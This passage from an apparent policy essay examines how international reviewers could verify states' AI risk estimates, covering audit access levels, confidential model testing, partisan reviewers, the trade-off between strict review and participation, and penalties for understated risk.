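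Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks on whether a state used its declared computing as it claims, and whether it has any that it did not declare. Three use hardware: security features inside chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence services. Each layer, if complete, could in principle verify compliance by itself, so the layers back each other up. States could start on the human layers soon, but Baker and colleagues expect determined states to get around the hardware layers until much more research is done.

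Baker and colleagues also warn that a review is only as good as its weakest part. Suppose reviewers would catch a false test score 70 per cent of the time but a hidden model only 10 per cent. A state that wants to cheat will hide a model, so its chance of being caught is 10 per cent, well short of the 25 per cent in the first example.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) discusses how to turn governance goals into "concrete, checkable claims". Its authors, who include Chinese and Western researchers, describe oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. They say that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that arrangements acceptable to both countries will need more research and testing. Joint work like this is useful because neither government is likely to trust equipment that only the other side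 designed. The Institute for Progress recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical capacity for verification together.

Reviewers can check many of the claims in a risk estimate. If an assessor states that testers ran a certain model 50 times with a budget of 50 million tokens, reviewers can confirm this from logs or by rerunning some of the tests. Methods for tracking chips would help them check that the list of systems is complete. But a prediction that safeguards will stop 80 per cent of next year's attackers is a judgement, and no device can verify it. Baker and colleagues accept that even perfect verification of a technical rule would not show whether the rule addresses the danger.

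Scher and Thiergart come closest to this problem in an appendix on safety cases, which are developers' structured arguments that their systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In their scheme, an international body approves or rejects the argument, and inspectors then check that the developer does what it promised. A developer can argue that the model is not capable enough to do serious harm, which corresponds to the chance of success in a risk estimate, or that controls will contain the model, which is much like the safeguard credit. Reviewers could repeat some of the experiments behind either argument, but someone would still have to decide whether the argument is good.

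The best available check on judgements is probably a second opinion. A panel that the state did not choose could take the verified inputs, make its own judgements and publish its estimate next to the state's. If the state's estimate is 0.0006 and the panel's is 0.004, readers can see that the difference comes from judgement and how large it is. The panel could be wrong. Even the inputs may mislead both sides, since MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's report says that evaluating frontier models "remains a difficult problem".

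### What different levels of access can reveal

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out what outside auditors could establish about an AI company at four levels of access. Assessors get most of their information from companies, so the levels also indicate what an international review could achieve. The costs are rough estimates.

| Level | Length | Approximate cost | Could reveal | Would miss |
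|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, and any deliberate concealment |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | Cherry-picked results, and gaps between policy and practice | Undeclared training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment, including major undeclared training runs | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, and collusion between several parties |
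| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Level 2 would be enough to expose an assessor who reported only the lowest of several scores, and any state with a frontier developer could afford it, but it would not expose a government determined to lie. Brundage and colleagues think that verifying safety cooperation between the United States and China may require level 4. In January 2026 they considered level 4 infeasible, but thought it might become possible in late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

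### Secrets

A state will resist any review that might let a rival copy its model's weights. Reviewers must also keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can train its model to fail the test. Cryptography offers one answer to both problems. An article in Lawfare explains that one party can run agreed code on its private data while the other confirms that the right code ran on the right data and sees only the result.

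Methods for testing AI models confidentially already exist. *Attestable Audits* (2025) presents a prototype that tests Meta's Llama 3.1 inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that keeps both the model and the test questions confidential. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have tried a similar arrangement, but only on small systems that were not in real use. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could break current versions.

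Until the technology improves, reviewers could borrow a method from company mergers, in which a small "clean team" examines confidential files in a closed room and takes no part in decisions that could exploit the information. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often replace missing technology. But the states that most fear spying would then have to admit more foreign inspectors.

Military systems are harder to review because even their existence may be secret. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is fairly optimistic about verification in general but predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on AI in weapons. A review could leave weapons out and still cover general-purpose models, whoever runs them. Scher and Thiergart also propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors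 could visit the data centres without seeing anything else.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 is a precedent for leaving out what states will not let others inspect. It excluded underground tests, "the very category that required intrusive verification" (War on the Rocks). The exclusion made a treaty possible, but the nuclear powers went on testing underground. If states leave military models out of an AI risk estimate, they should at least label the total as incomplete. Otherwise, a government will have a reason to move its riskiest work into the military.

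### Partisan reviewers and fast releases

Reviewers from a rival state may leak what they learn or favour their own side, for example by overstating a competitor's risk to burden it with obligations. An agreement could assign reviewers by lot, as in the Gujarat trial, and require them to use the assessor's registered settings unless they explain why those are too weak. Brundage and colleagues want several independent teams at the highest level of access. If two teams from rival states reach the same result, that is strong evidence for it, because they had an incentive to disagree.

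Leaks are harder to prevent in a review between states than in a company audit. A company can sue an auditor who breaks a confidentiality agreement, but a lawsuit will not deter a foreign intelligence service. Technical limits on what reviewers can take away are therefore more dependable than legal ones. For example, a system could release only a pass or a fail. Such limits also make it harder for reviewers to investigate something odd.

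AI development moves quickly, which is a problem for any slow review. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks as a company changes its systems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a proposed American framework that would let developers release a model if the government's evaluator, CAISI, missed its deadline. Under that framework, CAISI could not block a release in any case. An evaluator with too few staff to meet its deadlines would then hardly constrain developers.

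Reviewers of national estimates could require a state to use a cautiously high risk value for a new model until they had examined it. The state would then want them to finish quickly. Reviewers from a rival state would have a reason to work slowly, so they would need a deadline, after which another state's institute could take over. Reviewers could examine slow-changing parts of the estimate, such as the choice of experts, once a year and repeat automated tests after each major release.

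### Strict review and participation

The most serious objection to strict review is that it drives states away. In Gan's model, cooperating raises each country's payoff by 1.5 before monitoring is counted, and the least monitoring that deters cheating initially lowers it by about 0.86. If monitoring lowered it by twice as much, both countries would refuse to join. The amount of monitoring needed also grows, because a cheat could catch up sooner as computing power increases. After about 19 months, the loss from monitoring exceeds the gain from cooperating. Gan leaves out the danger that monitoring exposes military or commercial secrets, so real governments would probably accept less of it than the model suggests.

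*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) adds that signatories are more likely to violate an agreement that leaves them too little sovereignty. States also want to be able to withdraw, since their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. An inspection regime that a government accepts under pressure could therefore produce more cheating than a milder one.

Some analysts would do without strict review for now. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two countries to exchange technical best practices instead of negotiating an arms-control deal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) considers agreement to do the same things "far less important" than both countries getting better at building AI safely. A government can learn from producing even a badly gamed estimate, because its officials have to collect the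 data.

A looser review that allows some gaming can cut total risk more than a strict one if it keeps more states in the agreement. Suppose ten states carry equal risk, and an honest estimate leads a state to halve its risk. If strict review keeps only four states in the agreement, total risk falls by 20 per cent. If looser review keeps all ten but gaming halves each state's reduction, total risk falls by 25 per cent. But if two of the ten carry 80 per cent of the risk, the outcome depends mostly on whether those two stay. Strict review would then cut total risk by 40 per cent if it kept only those two, and by 10 per cent if it kept only the other eight.

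The case for tolerance is therefore strongest if the United States or China would otherwise stay out. It is weaker if a false estimate does harm, for example by persuading other governments that they can relax their safeguards. Tolerance is also easier to justify when a state exploits what the rules permit than when it falsifies, because anyone who reads the rules and the state's working can see the exploitation.

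States could begin with checks that need little access, such as reviewing published calculations and registered choices, and agree at the outset on dates when inspection rights will widen. Without such dates, lenient terms tend to last, as Australia's concession under the Kyoto Protocol did. The EU gave Eurostat stronger audit powers only after Greece's second statistics scandal, but states may not get a chance to tighten the rules after an AI catastrophe.

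### Consequences of a failed review

The mildest consequence is publishing the findings. This takes little effort and needs no agreement on punishment, and it seems to have been enough to prompt China's crackdown on CFC-11. It works less well if nobody acts on the findings, as when lenders largely ignored Eurostat's published doubts about Greece for years.

Reviewers could also replace a doubtful value with a cautious one, without having to prove that anyone lied. In the invented estimate from earlier, the state claimed a safeguard credit of 0.8 and reported 0.0006 events a year. If reviewers could not verify the credit and imposed a default of 0.3, the estimate would rise to 0.0021, more than twice the agreed limit of 0.001.

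The value imposed on a state caught understating its risk must be worse for it than the honest one. If the state is just given the honest value, it loses only the 10 it tried to gain, and detection would have to be certain to deter it. If a more cautious value raises the loss to 15, the chance of detection must exceed 67 per cent. A loss of 40 requires a further penalty, such as losing access to other members' models or chips. Baker and colleagues list withdrawal of shared AI benefits, sanctions and export controls among the possible responses.

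In Gan's model, a country punishes the other's secret advance by resuming its own development. The threat is credible because resuming is worth 1.0 to the punishing country and waiting only 0.6. Few governments would abandon an agreement over one false test score, so threatening to do so would deter little. Smaller penalties that other states would actually impose are likely to work better.

Evidence will often be ambiguous. When it is, Baker and colleagues suggest that reviewers ask for clarification, then investigate the specific problem, then demand more intrusive checks. After that, reviewers could call for a temporary halt at particular computing facilities or a partial penalty. Escalating gradually gives an honest state several chances to explain an error, but a dishonest state could use the time to hide evidence.

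An agreement must also settle who decides on breaches and penalties. In nuclear non-proliferation, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks compliance and refers apparent breaches to governments, mainly through the UN Security Council. The same arrangement would protect the two states with the most advanced AI, the United States and China, because both can veto the Council's decisions. An agreement could avoid this by letting the reviewers impose cautious values themselves and leaving heavier penalties to a vote that excludes the accused state. Powerful states may refuse to join on those terms, although they might find an automatic rule that applies to everyone easier to accept than a verdict by their rivals.

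The decision-makers would also have to distinguish a company's deceit from a government's, and Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to do this. Other states can treat the company as responsible if its government reports the false data before the international reviewers find it, but can hold the government responsible too if it stays silent about something it should have noticed. This would give a national assessor its own reason to check the figures that companies supply.
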